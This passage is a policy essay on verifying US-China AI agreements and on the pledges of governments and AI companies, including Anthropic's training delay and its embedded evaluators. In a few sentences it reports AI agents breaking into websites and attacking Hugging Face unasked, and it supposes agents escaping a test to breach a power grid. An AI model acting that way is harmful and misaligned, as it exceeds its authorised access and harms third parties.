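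Research spending has been tiny compared with these costs. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one type of verification hardware and an expected $2–10 million in 2025 for a broader group.

### Protecting the developer's secrets

Rerunning a developer's training requires its code, data and model weights, which it is unlikely to give a foreign government. The proposed solution is a data centre that both sides secure. The inspecting side supplies and guards the computers, so the developer can't rig the results. The developer guards the room around them, blocks radio signals, controls every outgoing cable and searches people as they leave. Once the developer's secrets are inside, only a short answer, such as "pass" or "fail", leaves the data centre.

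Harack and colleagues propose combining a centre like this with specialised verification devices in ordinary data centres. They think this could work within a few years. It would ease the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, because inspectors could check compliance without learning much else.

A "fail" might result from a software fault rather than cheating. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate more closely, and only later demand a pause or impose a penalty. The two governments would need to agree on these steps in advance, because a short result from a sealed room gives them little evidence for settling a dispute.

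### A delayed training run

A company that postpones training its next model can keep its data centre busy serving customers or running smaller experiments. The building looks much the same from outside. Large training runs tend to draw high power steadily for weeks, so a rival with good power readings might notice one under way, but it could not tell which model the company was training. A model's release date doesn't show when it was trained, because the company may have finished it months earlier.

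Inspectors with access could compare records of what ran on each chip with meter readings. They could also examine the finished model's training history for work done during the promised pause. But if a data centre lacks the necessary equipment, installing it could easily take longer than a six-week delay.

No technical method can show when training would have started without the promise. Internal schedules and staff interviews might help, but a company could have planned the later date all along and presented it as a sacrifice.

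### Automated AI research

AI developers already use their models to write code, so a promise not to automate AI research would need a limit on how much the models may help. Automated research leaves few distinctive traces. An AI agent planning an experiment can run on the same chips as a chatbot helping a customer. A rival might notice that a company was improving its models faster or hiring fewer researchers, but either could have another explanation.

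Inspectors with access could sample the instructions employees gave to AI systems, and ask researchers who chose the experiments and who checked the results. But the more research a company automates, the fewer people there are to interview. Baker and colleagues suggest training AI systems that work as engineers to report violations themselves. Someone could remove that training, but that person would become a potential witness.

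The verification methods closest to being ready would probably miss a small group of research agents in a company that also runs millions of legitimate jobs. The Institute for Progress reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated research through international coordination. The institute recommends using the US–China dialogue to prepare verification measures.

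### A secret project

A promise not to run a secret project covers every building in the country, including those that inspectors don't know about. Tracking chips from the factory helps inspectors check such a promise. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so a register could record each chip's owner and location from manufacture until destruction. Inspectors would then visit a random sample of the chips to check that they were at their registered locations.

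Governments could test verification methods for later agreements by using them now to help enforce American export controls on AI chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes video inspections and live walkthroughs, in which a remote auditor directs someone with a camera around a data centre.

Chips sold before the register existed are a serious problem. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023. If a register missed 1% of 4 million H100s, the 40,000 missing chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in less than a day. The register would miss more chips if some were made in a country that admits no factory inspectors. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) covers only specialised AI chips, so it leaves open whether a rival could use consumer graphics chips to break a compute limit.

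Inspectors can use satellite images and power records to find suspicious sites, but this is less reliable if developers can split training among small sites, as Harack and colleagues assume. A state could also hide a site underground or underwater, so Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement. They still consider the images useful because a state that has to hide a site from satellites needs contractors, who might reveal it.

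People may therefore be the best source of evidence. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. If each of 200 people on a secret project had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, there would be an 87% chance that at least one did. With 20 people, the chance would be 18%. A government would choose loyal staff and watch them, so the real chances could be much lower. Baker and colleagues propose regular private meetings between employees and inspectors, along with rewards for reporting violations. Spies and intercepted messages could add evidence without the host's consent.

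Even combined, these methods could not prove that no secret project exists, but they could make such a project slower, more expensive and more likely to leak.

### Using AI against others

A promise not to use AI against other countries produces no evidence to check until someone breaks it. Even then, the victim of a cyberattack may struggle to prove who was responsible. Inspectors with access could look for weapons data in a model's training material. But the methods Baker and colleagues describe mainly cover projects using thousands of chips, and they note that small systems may often be enough for narrow military purposes. Harack and colleagues rate rules on AI-enabled weapons as verifiable only to a very limited degree today, and to a limited degree after five years of work.

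No inspection can establish what a government intends to do with a system that also has peaceful uses. In 2015 the United States and China agreed not to support cyber theft of trade secrets "with the intent" of helping their companies. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former American diplomat, calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable because neither country trusts the other to judge intent.

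A state might do better to restrict what its hardware can do. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe a security processor housed with each AI chip in a tamper-resistant case. The processor could let others check claims about what the chip had done and would do in future. In some versions, it would also block jobs that broke agreed rules. Aarne and Petrie discuss using such devices to protect countries' sovereignty or preserve a balance of power, which are the main concerns behind a neutrality pledge.

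Both sides would have to trust the device. They could design it together, or pass every instruction through two processors, one from each bloc, and lock the device if their results differed. Inspectors would also take apart some finished devices. If they tested one in every 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. But a thief who wanted to copy a single powerful model might need only one compromised device, which inspectors would have a 0.1% chance of finding.

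Aarne and Petrie argue that agreements based on these devices could be stable under reasonable assumptions. Their simple model treats actions and outcomes as all-or-nothing. They expect retaliation to deter detectable attacks on the system, so their argument depends on the detection condition from game theory.

Devices that enforce rules could also add stability by giving rivals time to respond when a state leaves an agreement. If the agreement relies only on inspection, the state can start racing immediately, but if its chips block forbidden jobs, it first has to defeat the locks or make new chips. But whoever controls the locks might use them to disable a rival's chips, so Aarne and Petrie think that neither bloc should design the other's security processor alone.

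### A complete draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) combines many of these methods. The draft agreement would halt progress toward superintelligence, potentially for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on its executive council.

The draft bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have been illegal. Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips, and the coalition would track new ones. Monitors would determine whether chips were training new models or only running existing ones. The draft also bans research that advances toward superintelligence or would make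 the agreement harder to verify. It relies partly on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce that ban.

These limits are much stricter than those in most verification research. Ten H100s could reach 10²² FLOP in a month, while Baker and colleagues designed their methods for thousands of chips running for several months. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

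Any fixed limit also becomes less effective as researchers find ways to train better models with less compute. Baker and colleagues doubt that verification could hold back a given capability indefinitely. The ban on research is meant to slow these efficiency gains, so the agreement's durability depends on one of its hardest promises to check. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that advances in AI could undermine their proposal. They also acknowledge that the United States would lose its lead, that secrets could leak and that the proposal lacks political support, so they include a version that governments could introduce in stages.

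### What one side can show by itself

A company or government can provide some evidence without waiting for its rivals. It can publish the locations of its chips, invite foreigners to count them and protect employees who report broken promises. It can also admit independent auditors or embed outside evaluators in the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes standard assurance levels that define what an audit can and cannot establish. It also recommends checking how companies use models internally, which matters for a promise about automated research.

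A developer can also allow confidential tests of a model. With confidential computing, the developer and the tester both encrypt their material and agree on a program that may read it. The chip runs only that program and signs the result, so neither side sees the other's secrets. Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined have tried this. Lawfare says others could use the approach at scale today. That may be true when both parties want the test to work, but a government trying to evade a treaty could put far more effort into defeating the chip's security.

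It is easier for a developer to show that it did something than that it did nothing else. It could show how it trained a particular model without accounting for all its other chips. But to prove that it had postponed all large training runs, it would have to account for every chip it owned or rented. A developer could make a more modest pledge that, for two months, the chips in one named data centre would only run existing models. Inspectors could eventually check that with the methods above, although the developer could still train models elsewhere.

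The rival also has to trust the instruments. If an American company chooses the auditor and designs the meters, China can reasonably discount the results. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that reporting by developers does not replace outside verification. Only an arrangement between the two countries can provide a data centre that both guard, devices that both have examined and a chip register that covers both.

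One-sided evidence may still help to start talks. The Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) quotes a social media account linked to Chinese state media as saying that substantive discussions could begin only after the United States showed that its safety rules worked on its own companies. This may be a bargaining position, but the United States could test it without first getting access to a Chinese data centre.

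### Whether a pact can work without trust

David Sacks rejects the idea of an AI agreement with China. He told Fox News that "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to the same Associated Press report, from September 2026. He argued that, unlike in the Cold War, the United States could not tell whether the other side was honouring its commitments.

Sacks is largely right about the present. Harack and colleagues also think that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computing. But they think engineers could solve this problem, and Sacks gives no reason to doubt that. He also treats all promises alike, although a register of new chips would be much easier to check than a ban on automated research.

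Shlomit Wagman, who once led Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, had addressed the same objection two days before the Associated Press report. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) accepts that the two countries distrust each other and that perfect verification is impossible, but argues that a pact can still work if cheating is likely enough to be detected and the consequences are serious enough. The countries would agree on warning signs instead of negotiating a permanent speed limit. If those signs appeared, such as a rapid rise in automated AI research or new attempts by models to manipulate tests, developers would slow down or pause specified work.

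Wagman shows that an agreement does not need trust, but she does not show that the necessary checks exist. Several of her warning signs would appear first inside a company, where a rival can't see them. A government that found one would have a reason to hide it, because reporting it would oblige its own developers to slow down. Her pact therefore needs much of the access that Sacks thinks China would never give. Kimmel, too, describes China as hesitant to offer the transparency that arms control requires.

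Some researchers from both countries are nevertheless working on the problem together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) draw on past cooperation to examine what the two countries could verify. They recommend turning broad goals into specific, checkable claims. They discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and ways to develop verification tools that both sides would trust. They don't claim that a full system is ready. Some methods are more mature than others, and finding arrangements that both countries would accept will take more research, testing and discussion with officials and companies.

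A unilateral pledge could help with testing the verification equipment. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies volunteer for pilot projects and that experts then try to defeat the equipment. An American developer could offer part of a data centre and let Chinese engineers try to hide a training run from the sensors. If they succeeded, both countries would learn about the weakness before relying on the equipment in a treaty.

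## The record of AI pledges by governments

Governments have made few AI pledges that would limit their own conduct. The clearest case of a rival matching such a pledge concerns only who decides to use nuclear weapons.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

In the summer of 2022, the United States, Britain and France promised in a joint paper to a conference reviewing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to keep humans in control of, and involved in, every action "critical to informing and executing" decisions about using nuclear weapons. That October, the Pentagon repeated the promise in its Nuclear Posture Review, which sets out American nuclear policy. The American pledge therefore had the support of two allies almost from the start, but this is little evidence of whether a rival would follow.

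In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, said publicly that the United States would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia. China did not seem eager. In July it suspended nuclear arms control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan. In September, at a conference in Seoul on military AI, it declined to join about 60 countries in endorsing a document with much the same wording on nuclear weapons.

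Two months later, on 16 November, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Biden's national security adviser told reporters in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before.

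In the Lima statement, China agreed to less than the three allies had promised in 2022. The allies' pledge covers actions that inform a decision as well as the decision itself. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a satellite warning of incoming American missiles was false and reported a malfunction. His role was to inform a decision, so a machine could take over his job without breaching the Lima statement. Theorists of cheap talk would expect such vagueness between rivals.

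Neither side gave up anything it seems to have wanted by promising not to let a machine start a nuclear war. Few leaders would hand over that power, so an aggressive government would make the promise as readily as a peaceful one. A rival therefore learns almost nothing from it about the government's wider intentions. But the promise is fairly easy to believe for the same reason.

The American pledge and invitation came before the Chinese statement and may have led to it. But the two presidents settled the wording in a meeting, and Beijing may also have wanted a friendly result with a departing president. Telling these explanations apart would require records of the Chinese discussions.

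### Why no verification followed

Biden had two months left in office, and the arms control talks where experts might have discussed verification were suspended. The technical obstacles would have been worse. To check the promise, inspectors would have to examine the software that connects radars, commanders and missiles, which is among a nuclear state's most closely guarded secrets. An inspector who learned how it worked might also learn how to disable it, which is an extreme form of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. A government could also change the software soon after an inspection.

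Verification matters even when no state intends to cheat, because a state could gradually lose human control over its nuclear weapons without deciding to. A president may have less than ten minutes to respond to a missile warning. If AI systems assess the warning and rank the options, the president may do little more than confirm the machine's recommendation. That would comply with the Lima statement while removing most of its value.

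In December 2024, Congress somewhat strengthened the American pledge by making it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. A later Congress can repeal this policy, but less quietly than an administration can revise a policy document.

### The vote at the United Nations

The following year Mexico tried to turn these statements into a general rule. The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. It urged nuclear states to publish policies to that effect and, "without prejudice to national security", to inform relevant forums voluntarily about how they carry them out. It also took note of the Chinese-American statement and the British and French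 one, and encouraged others to make similar declarations.

The General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it. The United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea were among those that voted against it, according to the United Nations. China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean research school.

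Three governments thus voted against a resolution that resembled their own pledge, though this does not show that they have abandoned the pledge. The resolution covers whole communications systems, a wider subject than decisions to use nuclear weapons, and even some countries without such weapons had doubts about the drafting. The United Nations transcript *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) records that Switzerland voted in favour but thought the text neglected what is distinctive about human control of nuclear weapons. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between AI's risks and its opportunities. Egypt's delegate complained that Mexico had softened the text to win over the nuclear states, which "still elected to turn their back".

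Publishing a policy and voluntarily reporting on it would be a very small step towards verification and would involve no inspectors. If nuclear states will not endorse even that in a non-binding resolution, they are unlikely to accept anything stricter soon.

Russia is the only invited country that has not matched the pledge. It inherited a Soviet system called Perimeter, designed to order a retaliatory strike if an attack killed the leadership. Former Soviet officers have said that the system left the last step to people in a bunker, so Russia might be able to make the promise without changing anything. Russia has opposed UN texts on military AI more consistently than any other major power. When a UN committee first voted on the subject in 2024, 165 countries voted in favour and only Russia and North Korea voted against (the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications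 of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*).

The United States voted with the majority that year, but a change of president reversed its position within a year. In 2025 it voted against a similar resolution, objecting to a regime of "centralized control over a critical technology", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

The disagreement has since spread beyond weapons. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved a scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2. The Republic reports that Russia and China voted for it, while the United States voted against it and called it an overreach. That November another committee approved a draft on the UN's role in governing non-military AI by 79 votes to 57, with the United States and the European Union objecting (the EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided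 vote* (2026)). An agreement that needed an international inspectorate would be hard to set up through the UN while the United States, the leading AI power among its members, holds these objections.

### The Political Declaration on military AI

The United States had earlier invited other countries to adopt its own rules on military AI. At a conference in The Hague in February 2023, it published the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Countries that endorse it say they should review AI weapons for compliance with international law, test them thoroughly, train the people who use them, have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways.

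The first version also included the promise of human control over nuclear weapons. The American government removed it before opening a revised version for endorsement that November. The change made the text easier for a wide range of countries to accept, most of which have no nuclear weapons, but also removed the most specific limit on a nuclear state.

By late 2024, 58 countries had endorsed the Political Declaration, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but not China or Russia. Support for the American anti-satellite pledge followed a similar pattern.

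Nobody checks whether the governments that endorsed the declaration comply with it, and most of its measures leave each government to judge its own conduct. Its current standing is also doubtful. A country can stop acting on it without formally withdrawing, and the American votes of 2025 suggest that the United States, which sponsored the declaration, has lost interest in promoting common rules of this kind.

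### China's declared positions

China has also made promising statements. In April 2018, at UN talks in Geneva on conventional weapons, its delegation called for a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. A Chinese working paper from the same month listed five characteristics of such weapons, including that nobody could stop them once they had started and that they could learn by themselves, beyond what humans expected.

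Hardly any general would want a weapon with all five characteristics. If the ban covers only weapons that have all five, a drone that chose and killed its own targets would remain legal as long as it had an off switch. China could therefore support the ban while barely limiting its own programmes. Its rivals could do the same, so the proposal might still be a modest starting point for a treaty.

Two later Chinese texts come closer to a neutrality pledge. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, China called on countries, especially major ones, not to seek absolute military advantage. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it opposed using AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs or endanger their sovereignty. These positions partly overlap with Patell and Guest's idea of restraint.

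But both statements are advice to everybody. China did not say what it would do if it gained a large lead, or name anything it would refrain from building. A rival would also weigh these statements against China's ambitions. Under its 2017 national AI plan, China aims to become the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told the broadcaster VOA for *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the Chinese military is using AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries can.

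None of the other pledges in this record is a neutrality pledge. A pledge to keep AI under full human control would still allow a human to use it to attack another country, and the Political Declaration regulates how armies use AI without limiting whom they may use it against. The American government has moved away from neutrality. The Arms Control Association quotes President Trump's call to win a race for "global dominance in artificial intelligence", and a neutrality pledge would renounce roughly that goal.

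Middle powers have mostly asked others for restraint. Besides Mexico's work on nuclear weapons, many of them support a treaty on autonomous weapons. A UN resolution calling for the groundwork for such a treaty won 156 votes in committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), and a later resolution had the support of 163 states, according to the campaign's *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. In 2018, Belgium's parliament asked the government to ensure that Belgian forces never deploy killer robots. This is a promise about Belgium's own conduct, but it covers a type of weapon, not taking sides in a contest for AI.

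### The incident channel and the dialogue

The United States and China turned to AI in general in September 2026, when Xi visited Washington. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). But on 25 September the two governments announced that they would set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and what the Chinese foreign ministry called "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). The American account was similar but called the technology "super intelligence", a term that the White House said both leaders had agreed on (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The dialogue was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

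This was a negotiated exchange, so neither part is a unilateral pledge. Neither part limits anyone's AI, but a working channel would make it less likely that a country retaliates because it mistakes an accident for an attack. For example, if AI agents from an American company escaped a test and broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate. In the Straits Times report, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how Washington would persuade Beijing otherwise. OpenAI's agents had already broken into websites that year, including an Australian government data portal.

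In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he wanted each side to be able to warn the other quickly about serious incidents involving its models (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026)). The governments had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). Nor had they defined an incident. The investor Stephen Wu asked in the Straits Times report whether the word covered a stolen model, an AI-assisted break-in or a market crash.

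Calls on earlier hotlines between the United States and China have gone unanswered. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An AI channel would have the further problem that a government sending a warning would be admitting that one of its own developers had lost control of something.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

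Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him giving two different rules, that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions".

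The two rules differ greatly. Some air defence systems already fire at incoming missiles without a human approving each shot, because people react too slowly. The broader rule would forbid this, but the narrower one probably would not. The narrower rule is also unclear. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm every strike.

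Chinese accounts were more general. The state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi said the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). According to Centrum.cz, the Chinese foreign ministry did not mention limits on military systems. VOA reports that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

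If Bessent's account is right, the two countries have extended the Lima statement from nuclear weapons to all major military operations. But a rival can rely on a promise only if both sides know what was promised. Biden's White House published the Lima wording, and the UN later quoted it, whereas a Chinese official could disown Bessent's version by saying that Xi never agreed to it.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in November, as they had planned in September. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed to create some shared safety mechanisms (TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*), and China promised closer cooperation on AI in its account (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). In early December it was unclear whether the formal dialogue had begun regular work or whether anyone was answering the incident channel. AI regulation was on the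 agenda for the leaders' next meeting, in Miami on 14 and 15 December (*Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami*, 2026).

### Restraint in talks, competition in chips

Both governments kept competing while they talked. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. The rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule took effect on the day the presidents met.

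China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures. Two weeks later, Beijing announced export controls on certain walking robots, starting on 29 December. According to *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami*, Reuters expected restrictions on some AI products to follow, although China may not have intended these steps as a response to the chip rule.

At the summit, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" or anything else that would "control or stifle" AI, VOA reports, but he added that "we have to watch it". Bessent told CNBC that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead, and he saw no conflict between this and the agreement on military decisions.

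A rule that a human must approve a major attack doesn't slow anyone's research, so two countries can keep it while developing AI as fast as they like. Their agreement on such a rule is therefore not evidence that they would accept limits on development. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that Trump felt free to allow talks because he was confident of America's lead, and that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. If Chan is right about the motive, a Chinese breakthrough could end the talks when they are most needed.

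The chip rule also affects the prospects for verification, partly by antagonising Beijing. Licences also give Washington a partial record of where advanced chips are, which is the kind of information an agreement would need. But the record belongs to the United States, which uses it to hold China back. A Chinese official asked to join a shared chip register could reasonably suspect that it was a better way of enforcing the export controls.

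Trump may also be less able to keep his promises than he was in September. His party lost both houses of Congress on 3 November, and the economist Guo Shan, quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, thinks this leaves him less room to deliver on them. The effect on AI is harder to predict because some Democrats want far more restraint than he does. One of them, Yassamin Ansari, has called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. A pledge that Congress supported would be more durable than one that depended on Trump's friendship with Xi.

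### How far the pledges have got

Governments have hardly had to believe one another's AI pledges so far, because they have risked nothing on them. The United States did not change its nuclear posture after the Lima statement on the assumption that China would honour it, so it had little to lose if China did not. A government that slowed its own AI programme because of a rival's promise would have much more to lose, and the existing pledges are no evidence of how a government would decide whether to take that risk.

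The record on reciprocation is better, though it depends mostly on one case. China matched part of the American nuclear pledge 28 months later, after a direct invitation and a meeting between the two presidents. It did so only once and in weaker wording, and Russia has not followed. China's case resembles the arms control cases in which a pledge helped when leaders were already talking and the rival lost nothing by agreeing.

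None of these pledges has led to verification. The dialogue's agenda comes closest, since Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Testers who agreed on methods might later be able to check each other's results. But before accepting a limit, a rival would need to know how many models the other country has trained, and a shared test shows only what a particular model can do.

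## The record of pledges by AI companies

Some companies have gone further than governments by promising to slow their own AI development. Anthropic has made more of these promises than most and has revised them several times, so rivals can judge it on a few years of conduct.

### From a promise to pause to a call for coordination

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause if its safeguards fell short of what its models required. The promise did not depend on what other companies did. In theory it bound Anthropic, because breaking it would have embarrassed the company in front of its customers and staff.

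Anthropic dropped the promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, so it never had to break it. A party that writes its own pledge can usually rewrite it. Withdrawing a promise openly is more honest than quietly ignoring it, and it gives rivals some warning. But a rival that had slowed down because of the 2023 policy would have lost its assurance even though no one had violated the policy.

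In June Anthropic supported a coordinated, verifiable pause and said that a pause by one company alone would mainly change who led. Tech Trenches called this conditional pledge "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". That criticism is too harsh if the other companies also want to stop, since a conditional promise may be enough in an assurance game. But the condition would be very hard to meet with several competitors and nobody checking on them.

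The following month, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Institute for Progress (IFP) breaks it down into three claims: that the companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that building the option to slow it down is a good response. The signatories asked the US government to act but did not promise to change their own work.

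The letter is still useful evidence about the danger. The people who signed it can see how far automation has gone. Many of them presumably also own shares in the companies they want to be able to slow, so they don't have the obvious motive to exaggerate that a competitor would.

### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei adopted the employees' phrase. He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

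Amodei proposed three steps: each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would coordinate with one another, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The evaluators, outsiders with ongoing access similar to an employee's, would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Amodei considers such evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and he committed Anthropic to admitting them without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, pledged that his company would do the same.

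Anthropic began carrying out its promise about a month later. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had started to receive this kind of access. The team's six members have company hardware, office space and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The team can publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may remove only limited kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of how its models are built.

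The right to publish matters because an evaluator can be called independent without having it. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission. METR was the only evaluator in the top tier, where it can also say publicly what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

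As of that October report, OpenAI had only promised a matching step. An outsider could therefore compare what Anthropic's evaluators had been allowed to do with OpenAI's promise, but not with anything OpenAI had done.

Six people may be too few. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners and that a small team will leave many internal documents unread. He is probably right about a general audit, but checking whether a company has started a large training run is a narrower task. Such a run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, and many employees know about it, so six people could do that check fairly well if Anthropic gives them complete schedules and computing records.

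METR has already published one important finding about Anthropic, which let METR's researchers review internal data and interview staff. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that they estimated the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. This finding does little to make Anthropic look cautious, so METR's willingness to publish it suggests some independence. But investors might well have welcomed the news, so Anthropic had less reason to object to it than it would have to a report of a broken promise.

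### What the six-week delay gave up

Amodei announced the delay in his second essay, published on 30 November. In the passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, he wrote that Anthropic had decided to require better security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend) than it then had before training its next generation of models. He wrote that the company was not responding to an incident. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that smaller research projects continued and that Anthropic would extend the delay if its safeguards were still inadequate in January.

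The smaller projects make the delay less of a setback, because researchers can use the time to test ideas for the next model. A run that starts six weeks late may therefore produce a somewhat better model than the original run would have. Amodei concedes in his notes that this makes up for part of the delay but by no means all of it, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

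How much Anthropic gave up also depends on what six weeks is compared with. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead over an American competitor, but only about a fifth of the six-to-seven-month lead that ChinaTalk estimates America has over China. If Anthropic's research is moving twice as fast as it did last year, six weeks now is worth about twelve weeks of progress at last year's pace, but the other 46 weeks of the year would still produce 92 weeks' worth.

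The six-week delay is short compared with what Amodei thinks safety requires. In September he wrote that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticizes Amodei for asserting, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If alignment is harder than Amodei believes, a few weeks of careful work would not make AI much safer.

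Anthropic also had a selfish reason for part of the delay. It wanted better protection for its model weights, and even a company that cared only about profit would want to stop thieves from copying its most valuable product. A rival should therefore give Anthropic less credit for time spent on security than for time spent on alignment, although alignment has commercial value too, because customers prefer models that behave predictably.

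The other measures may be more informative. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), which could cost it sales. It is also moving more than 100 additional people to safety and security work, some of them leaders of capabilities research, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Reassigning staff is harder to reverse than changing a date in a calendar. Los Alamos similarly lost some of its readiness to test when its staff moved to other work during the nuclear moratorium of 1958. Outsiders can also see some of these moves, because researchers change their job titles and publish on new subjects.

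But Diario TI notes that Amodei presents all of these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. A rival that wanted to match them would not know how long they would last.

### Checking the delay and the 14-day rule

Embedded evaluators could partly answer Tech Trenches' complaint that outsiders cannot see the training run's dates. METR's team had access by mid-October, before the original November start date, so it might be able to establish whether Anthropic had planned to start in November and whether any large run began early. If METR publicly confirmed Anthropic's claim, outsiders would no longer have to rely on the company's word alone. A Chinese official might still not accept it, since METR is an American organisation that Anthropic chose.

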